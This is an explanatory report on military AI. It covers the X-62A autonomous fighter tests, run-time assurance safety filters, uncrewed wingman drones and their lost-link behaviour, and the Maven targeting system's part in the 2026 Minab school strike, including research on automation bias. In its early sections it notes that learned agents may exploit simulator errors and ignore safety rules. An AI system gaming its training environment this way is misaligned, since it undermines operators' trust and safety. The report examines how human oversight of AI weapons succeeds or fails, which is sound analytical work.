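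The winning agent beat the human pilot in all five fights, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to follow pilots' safety rules. It could make head-on gun attacks, which those rules forbid in practice fights. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does.

### Twenty-one flights

A simulator never matches the aircraft exactly. In a real aircraft, controls respond a little late, sensors are noisy and the air is rough, so an agent that has learned to exploit an error in the simulator may fail in flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly simulator-trained agents to measure the difference. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew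 it several times over the following days.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that work. The teams could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, and they sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. The line count is a poor measure of how much the learned part changed, because retraining can replace every number in a network without altering any code. The 21 flights therefore tested a series of different controllers.

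In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the agent and take the controls, but never had to during the dogfights.

If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two jets, they would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who saw the agent turn the wrong way at that distance would hardly have had time to react. An agent may also fly in ways that no human would, so an odd manoeuvre could be a mistake or a good tactic. The gradual build-up and the limits in the aircraft's own software probably did more to protect the crews than their readiness to intervene.

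Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose of the dogfights was to show that machine-learning agents could be tested safely. The dogfights did not establish that the agents fly better than people. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials refused to say how often the X-62A had won.

The fights were also much simpler than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and had not faced jamming or an uncooperative opponent. The aircraft had flown only air-to-air missions. Most air combat now takes place beyond visual range, where the hard decisions are when to switch on the radar and when to fire a missile.

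The Air Force has since begun to fill one of these gaps. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight such flights. Even if all 27 succeeded, the agent could still have a failure rate of one in ten, because an agent with that rate would complete 27 in a row about 6 percent of the time. The calculation applies only to conditions like those of the test.

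At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, agents have also begun to fly F-16s from the operational fleet. DARPA (2026) reported that a kit lets the pilot in the cockpit change between human and AI control with a switch. The pilot is on the loop, monitoring the agent. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the outgoing head of the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and whether people could trust it.

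### Run-time assurance

If engineers cannot verify a learned controller, they can place a simpler system that they can verify between it and the aircraft, an approach called run-time assurance. In one design, a monitor hands control to a backup program or a pilot when the aircraft nears a limit. The backup must take over early enough to recover the aircraft from whatever state the learned controller has left it in. The X-62A has a safety trip system of this general kind, which is why developers could try new agents so quickly.

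Another design leaves the learned controller in charge but corrects its commands. One way to calculate the correction is a control barrier function, a measure of how far the aircraft is from a limit. For a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, the measure could be the height above 5,000 feet, and the rule could be that the aircraft may descend each second by no more than a tenth of that height:

- At 7,000 feet it may descend at up to 200 feet per second.
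- At 6,000 feet the maximum is 100 feet per second. If the agent commands 150, the filter reduces it to 100.
- At 5,100 feet the maximum is 10 feet per second.

The aircraft can get ever closer to the limit but cannot cross it, whatever the agent commands. A real filter must also enforce several limits at once and allow for the time an aircraft takes to change its rate of descent.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on the X-62A from 9 to 20 September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The result is encouraging because the mathematics is the same whoever gives the commands. But a person was flying, and a learned agent might give faster or stranger commands, so these tests do not replace tests with an agent in control. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School also tested new safety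 rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.

Run-time assurance works only for limits that engineers can write down and the aircraft can measure, such as altitude, speed and distance from another aircraft. A rule against shooting at friendly aircraft is easy to write but depends on identifying them correctly. The missile system on the Gettysburg had a check of that kind, but it failed to stop the cruiser from firing at two American jets because IFF was not working properly.

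### The wingmen

The Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). It has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Their prototypes carry the prefix Y. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, less than two years after the programme began, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force details first test flight of YFQ-42A*. The YFQ-44A followed at the end of October. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that Anduril had planned for it to fly semi-autonomously from the start, to skip some of the usual testing.

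In spring 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert, and the type stayed on the ground for a month. Both designs were still approved for production in June, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). An officer told reporters that the aircraft cost about a third as much as an F-35A, which would be some $28 million each. At that price, commanders could risk them where they would not risk a crewed fighter.

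Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the autonomy software, which carries out a pilot's general orders by steering the aircraft, keeping it in formation and executing tactics. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which had won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Autonomy software usually combines written rules with learned parts, so the difficulty of checking a neural network may apply to only some of it.

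In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level orders in flight (Stassis 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The next month, Shield AI's software flew several wingmen in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

In early December two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer in the unit preparing the aircraft for service, who wanted to use the exercise to answer basic questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

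### Who authorises a shot

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first of the wingmen to fire a missile (Stassis 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Anduril's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, from an internal weapons bay (Rogoway 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

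The July test used a digital target. It showed that an operator's order could reach the aircraft and produce a launch, but nobody had to identify a real object in the sky. Australia had gone further in December 2025, when its MQ-28 drone hit a fighter-sized target drone with the same type of missile.

The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot selects one target aircraft and the software chooses when and from where to fire. F-106 pilots under SAGE did much the same when they held down the trigger while a computer timed the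 release.

How much the pilot decides depends on those parameters. If they specify one track, the wingman is a semi-autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive and needs no senior review. If they allowed it to fire at any hostile aircraft within a given area, the software would select the targets, and a human would have authorised the release only by setting the area.

### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

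Planners have suggested from three to eight wingmen for each crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that connecting so many sensors could overwhelm the person making "lethal decisions". He wants the choices that reach the pilot to be simple and largely intuitive. Simplifying them would save time, but software would then decide what to leave out.

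Experiments give a rough idea of how many vehicles one person can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance falls off once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

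These participants sat at a desk and had no aircraft of their own to fly. The table applies their 70 percent limit to a fighter pilot, assuming that flying and fighting take up 40 percent of the pilot's time and that each check on a wingman takes 15 seconds. The limit then leaves 30 percent of the pilot's time for the wingmen.

| Wingmen | Share of the pilot's time for each | Time from one check to the next | Distance flown in that time at 300 metres per second |
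|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50 seconds | 15 km |
| 3 | 10% | 150 seconds | 45 km |
| 8 | 3.75% | 400 seconds | 120 km |

With eight wingmen, each would fly without human attention for more than six minutes at a time. That may be acceptable on the way to a patrol area, but in a fight several wingmen are likely to need a decision at once. A second crew member could take over much of the work, as could an operator on the ground or in a larger aircraft if the radio link held.

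Adding automation does not always help. In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper published a simulation study in which 12 people each supervised one, two or four drones. Participants did better when the software proposed an action and waited for consent than when it acted unless they objected, even though the consent approach required more of them. The study did not test more than four drones or involve combat between fighters.

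### When the link is lost

The Air Force says the operator keeps command of a wingman "at all times", but an enemy will try to jam the radio link that makes this possible. Older drones such as the Reaper fly a preset route when they lose contact. This is less practical for a wingman close to enemy fighters. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each get 18 km closer in 30 seconds.

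If the link fails before the pilot has authorised a target, the wingman can hold its fire and leave or stay in formation using its own sensors. The choice is harder if the link fails between the order to attack and the launch. Breaking off would let an enemy stop any attack by jamming the link at the right moment. But if the wingman carries on, its software could switch to another target when nobody can call off the attack, as with a loitering munition. A time limit on each authorisation would reduce this risk. If it expired after 20 seconds, for example, the wingman could not act on an order several minutes old.

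A wingman that went on to choose new targets by itself would be an autonomous weapon system and would break the Air Force's promise. Pressure to allow this will grow if jamming is common, because a wingman that cannot fire is of little use to the pilot it is supposed to protect. Jamming would also probably cut off several wingmen at once, and when contact returned, the pilot would have to find out what each had been doing, probably in the middle of a fight.

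## Maven and target selection in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces picked many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers intelligence on one screen and proposes what to strike. The officers choosing targets had longer for each one than a fighter pilot supervising wingmen, who may have only seconds, but they had thousands to get through. On the first morning of the campaign, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

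### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than people could watch. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent 16-hour days looking for tiny anomalies. Mackworth's wartime experiments suggest they would have begun to miss things within the first hour. Maven's engineers used examples to train image-recognition models that could search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google, an early contractor, left the project after its employees protested in 2018.

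Finding objects faster did not speed up attacks much, because analysts still had to copy the results between PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System to replace them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to attack a target and suggests a route and a weapon. An officer can identify a target and assign a strike to it by clicking on the same screen.

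In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven. It began to replace Claude after falling out with Anthropic in early 2026. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents for Maven. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model that summarises the files on 500 sites strongly influences which ones an officer looks at first.

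On Sheridan's scale, a system that ranks targets and recommends a strike is at level 3 or 4, and one that also passes on the order once an officer approves is at level 5, with a human in the loop at all of these levels. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may not apply to Maven, which only proposes targets.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's image recognition, which fell below 30 percent in snow. The models have probably improved since. These figures matter most for vehicles and other things that move, while for a building the important information is usually a label that somebody typed into a database years earlier.

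### Which checks are optional

A building that American planners expect to attack in a future war is a "deliberate" target, which goes through a long process before anyone fires. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes the official six-phase cycle, from the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. The table shows where somebody might catch a mistake. It combines that account with Albergotti's interviews and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others.

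| Stage | What happens | Is the check required? |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Intelligence analysts describe the site, and officers add it to a target list and set the coordinates | Yes; doctrine calls for current data from all available sources |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff check that the information behind the target is accurate | No |
| Legal review | A military lawyer confirms that the target is lawful | Yes |
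| Decision | A commander decides whether to attack it, and how urgently | Yes |
| Last look | Reviewers go over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Usual practice |
| Image comparison | Software compares old and new satellite photographs pixel by pixel | Only if a reviewer has noticed something odd |

Most of these checks depend on the description written at the start. A lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base will correctly conclude that it is a lawful target, and a commander will see no reason to disagree. The checks most likely to turn up new evidence are vetting, which is optional, and the image comparison, which the reviewer has to request. A reviewer who has only the old description and a recent photograph may see nothing odd, but the change is obvious when the recent photograph is next to an older one.

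### Thirteen thousand targets

American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count of 8 April that Klare cites. The targets included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Just Security says that American forces selected more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. Neither account makes clear how many of these targets the software found and how many it retrieved from lists that people had compiled over decades. Retrieval seems more likely for fixed sites like naval bases.

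Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that the time needed to coordinate targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the two claims must refer to different tasks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. This suggests that "seconds" refers to how long a search takes, not how long a person spends on the result.

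A calculation gives an idea of how long that person could have had. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven had needed only about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Suppose that 20 reviewers were on duty throughout the first day and that each target needed review by only one of them.

- Twenty reviewers working for 24 hours provide 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes.
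- Divided among 1,000 targets, that is 28.8 minutes each.

This figure is a maximum for same-day reviews. It leaves no time for breaks, radio calls or proposals that the reviewers rejected, and it would fall to about 14 minutes if two people had to review each target. At the average pace of the next five weeks, about 340 targets a day, the same team would have had 84 minutes for each. However, staff could have reviewed deliberate targets long before the war, so some may have had days of attention.

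Officers may not use the full 29 minutes. One told Bloomberg in 2024 that she could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

A faster pace can also produce more mistaken strikes even if reviewers are just as careful. Suppose that one target entry in 100 is out of date and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these errors. At 100 targets a day, one mistake gets through every ten days, and at 1,000 a day, one gets through every day. If haste also lowers the reviewers' catch rate to seven out of ten, three get through every day. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be much better, but the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of targets unless the checking improves.

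### The morning of 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a former naval base building, inside the same outer wall as the base, which belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel army. Satellite photographs show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off, the watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls and a public website.

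AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews with people who had spoken to the families. At about 9:40 the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son but left two young relatives, who told him their own father was coming. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Several weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

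The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Video shows one hitting the naval base the same day, fragments from the site match the type, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use it. A land-attack Tomahawk flies to preset coordinates, so whoever set them had chosen the building, and the missile hit it accurately.

Accounts of the attack still differ. An earlier Just Security account says that three missiles hit the compound, that the head teacher moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first, and that the second hit that room. AP could not establish how many weapons hit the school. The timing matters because commanders can redirect current Tomahawks in flight. Somebody who recognised the mistake after the first missile could in theory have diverted the rest, but only if the missiles arrived minutes apart rather than almost together.

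### An old label and a note in another system

The American target database still labeled the school as part of the base. The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Officers at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used it to set the coordinates, according to a preliminary inquiry that the New York Times described on 11 March.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. An official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the finding did not reach enough of the staffs and agencies concerned. The Decoder reports that other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry in the target database.

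The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The Pentagon also keeps a "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for reducing harm to civilians, told AP it was well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and work on updating the list stopped.

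In July CNN reported a more serious allegation from three sources. They said that the target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials had bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says CNN also reported that the military had put off a review of the intelligence.

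AP's source says the people developing the targets did not know that the building was a school. That is compatible with CNN's account, because officials could have been warned that an entry was old without learning what had changed. But the warning makes the error harder to excuse. The officials in CNN's account knew that the information might be wrong and went ahead, whereas the officers at Karbala in 2003 did not know that their order would launch a missile. If the platform gave the same warning for hundreds of targets, though, officials may have come to see it as routine, as Navy pilots did with a ground-collision warning that went off too often. The AP and CNN accounts both rest on anonymous sources.

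### The death toll and the inquiry

Reports of the number killed range from 157 to 182. The best-documented figure comes from Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths. It spent months matching names to public records and identified 157 people, 123 of them children. The 34 adults included 26 staff members and five parents. Airwars thinks the true total is between 157 and 168.

Iranian state media soon settled on 168 dead. The New Arab attributes to them a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. Since Airwars found 123 children, the 168 in that version is probably the total death toll mislabelled as children, with the teachers counted twice. Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a figure of at least 175, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats. The Iranian government had reason to exaggerate and made heavy use of the victims in its propaganda,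 but its usual figure is fairly close to the independent count.

The American government has been slow to explain the attack. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and said in late June, "I don't think it was us." By then Central Command was reviewing the findings of the investigation it had ordered. Hegseth promised to release the report when the time was right. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

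Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported on 19 September, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that American officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its report needs corroboration, and AP and CNN provide some. AP's source says the military knew almost at once that it had carried out strikes nearby, though it took longer to confirm that one had hit a school. One of CNN's sources says officials understood within days how the mistake had happened.

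### Did AI play a part?

Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, agreed. They said the compound would have been on a list people had built over many years, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed changes in the photographs and a school that appeared in Iranian business listings.

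The dates support them on one point, that Claude cannot have caused the original failure to correct the label. The building had become a school by 2016, and the military added Claude to Maven in late 2024. AI may still have contributed to what happened next. If an officer asked Maven for naval sites in southern Iran, ranked by importance, the software could have taken the compound from the database and put it high on the list. Just Security's article suggests that a tool of this kind may have "laundered" the old label by making it look like fresh analysis. Klare writes that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had been on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also that it is unclear whether AI played a role.

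The pace of the campaign may have mattered even if no software was involved in selecting this target. Maven let a staff prepare ten times as many targets as before, and officials in a hurry reportedly bypassed the warnings. Haste explains the bypassed warnings better than the original error, because the 2019 note had gone unread for more than six years before the war, when nobody was rushing. A slower campaign would have given people more time to look at the wrong label, but they might still have approved the target.

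Albergotti also argues the opposite, that more AI could have saved the school. Software can compare every target with new photographs, online maps and business listings, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of sites. The argument is convincing for Minab, where the evidence was public. But the military already had software for comparing photographs, and it is unclear whether anyone used it to check the school. Shanahan, Project Maven's founder, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

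### Do people catch the computer's errors?

Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers who look at a wrong recommendation have a fair chance of noticing the error, though none tested Maven's users. The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers do have that chance.

Cummings and Guerlain's missile-retargeting study measured how much work one person could handle, not how often people accepted a bad suggestion. If its limit of about 70 percent busy time applies to target reviewers, they can use only about 20 of the 29 minutes in the earlier example. In a 2004 paper, Cummings argued that people given a computer's solution tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse.

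Michael Horowitz, who later supervised the revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and reported the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with almost no knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also relied more on advice when the task was hard or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

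This is a concern for Maven because a rapidly growing system has many users who know a little about it. Stanley reports that the number of Maven users had quadrupled to more than 50,000. But the study's participants were members of the public looking at pictures online, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained officers may do better, or may have more reason to defer to a system that their commanders praise.

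Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the decision to fire more directly in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, some marked as enemies and some as civilians. They then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave an opinion that the researchers had chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to little better than chance. The task was deliberately hard, and participants had no way to check the answer. Target reviewers can order a new photograph, so the result applies mainly to those who lack the time to do so or don't make a habit of it.

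Experts make the same mistake even with more time. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model and 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, which warned them that models can be wrong. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used only written cases, but it suggests that adding a few minutes per target would not be enough by itself to prevent such mistakes.

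Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that military testing has not caught up with this research. It says that tests of language models reveal little about how officers use them under stress and inside a chain of command, where over-reliance is most dangerous. A model that scores very well alone can still make a team perform worse if people stop checking the cases it gets wrong.

### Is approval at this pace nominal?

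Admiral Cooper answered critics that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the attack process or controls it. Maven is acceptable by that test because people approved the targets, but people also approved the attack on Minab, and their approval did not protect the school there.

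In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) brought the question to Congress, listing five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutes. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). None was listed as a serving official, so they could speak better about the general risk than about what reviewers at Central Command actually did. In the spring, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, had also said that approval could become a "mere formality".

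Stanley argued the other side in a statement in May, saying that Maven's engineers sat with soldiers, studied how they worked and built tools to "amplify human judgment". An analyst who no longer has to copy data between eight screens can spend that time thinking about the target. The argument is sound, within limits, and has a good precedent in the Norden bombsight, which took over the timing so that the bombardier could concentrate on the aim.

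Whether it holds depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Before Maven, a hypothetical staff with 100 working hours a day spends 54 minutes gathering data and 6 minutes on judgement for each target, so it can handle 100 targets. In this example, Maven cuts the gathering to 4 minutes.

| Targets per day | Total time for each | Time left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
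| 600 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

The same software can give people nine times as long to think about each target, or a third as long. In Iran, the number of targets rose tenfold, and the Pentagon presented the speed and the total as its main achievements. That suggests commanders used most of the saved time for more targets. Stanley's statement gives the number of targets struck but not how many proposals the reviewers rejected or how long they took, which would help to settle the argument. If reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the proposals were excellent or approval was a formality. Testers could find out which by secretly adding a few known errors to the list.

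Minab also differs from the other failures in which people had too little time. The speed of an incoming missile limited how long the Patriot crews had to decide, whereas the school was a fixed building and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. International law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a great deal is feasible for a fixed building in a planned attack. If checking a recent photograph and a public map took ten minutes per target, 20 reviewers could have checked all 1,000 first-day targets in a little over eight hours. A rule that blocked any target with old data until somebody had done this would have been harder to bypass than a warning, and most of the work could have been finished before the first launch.
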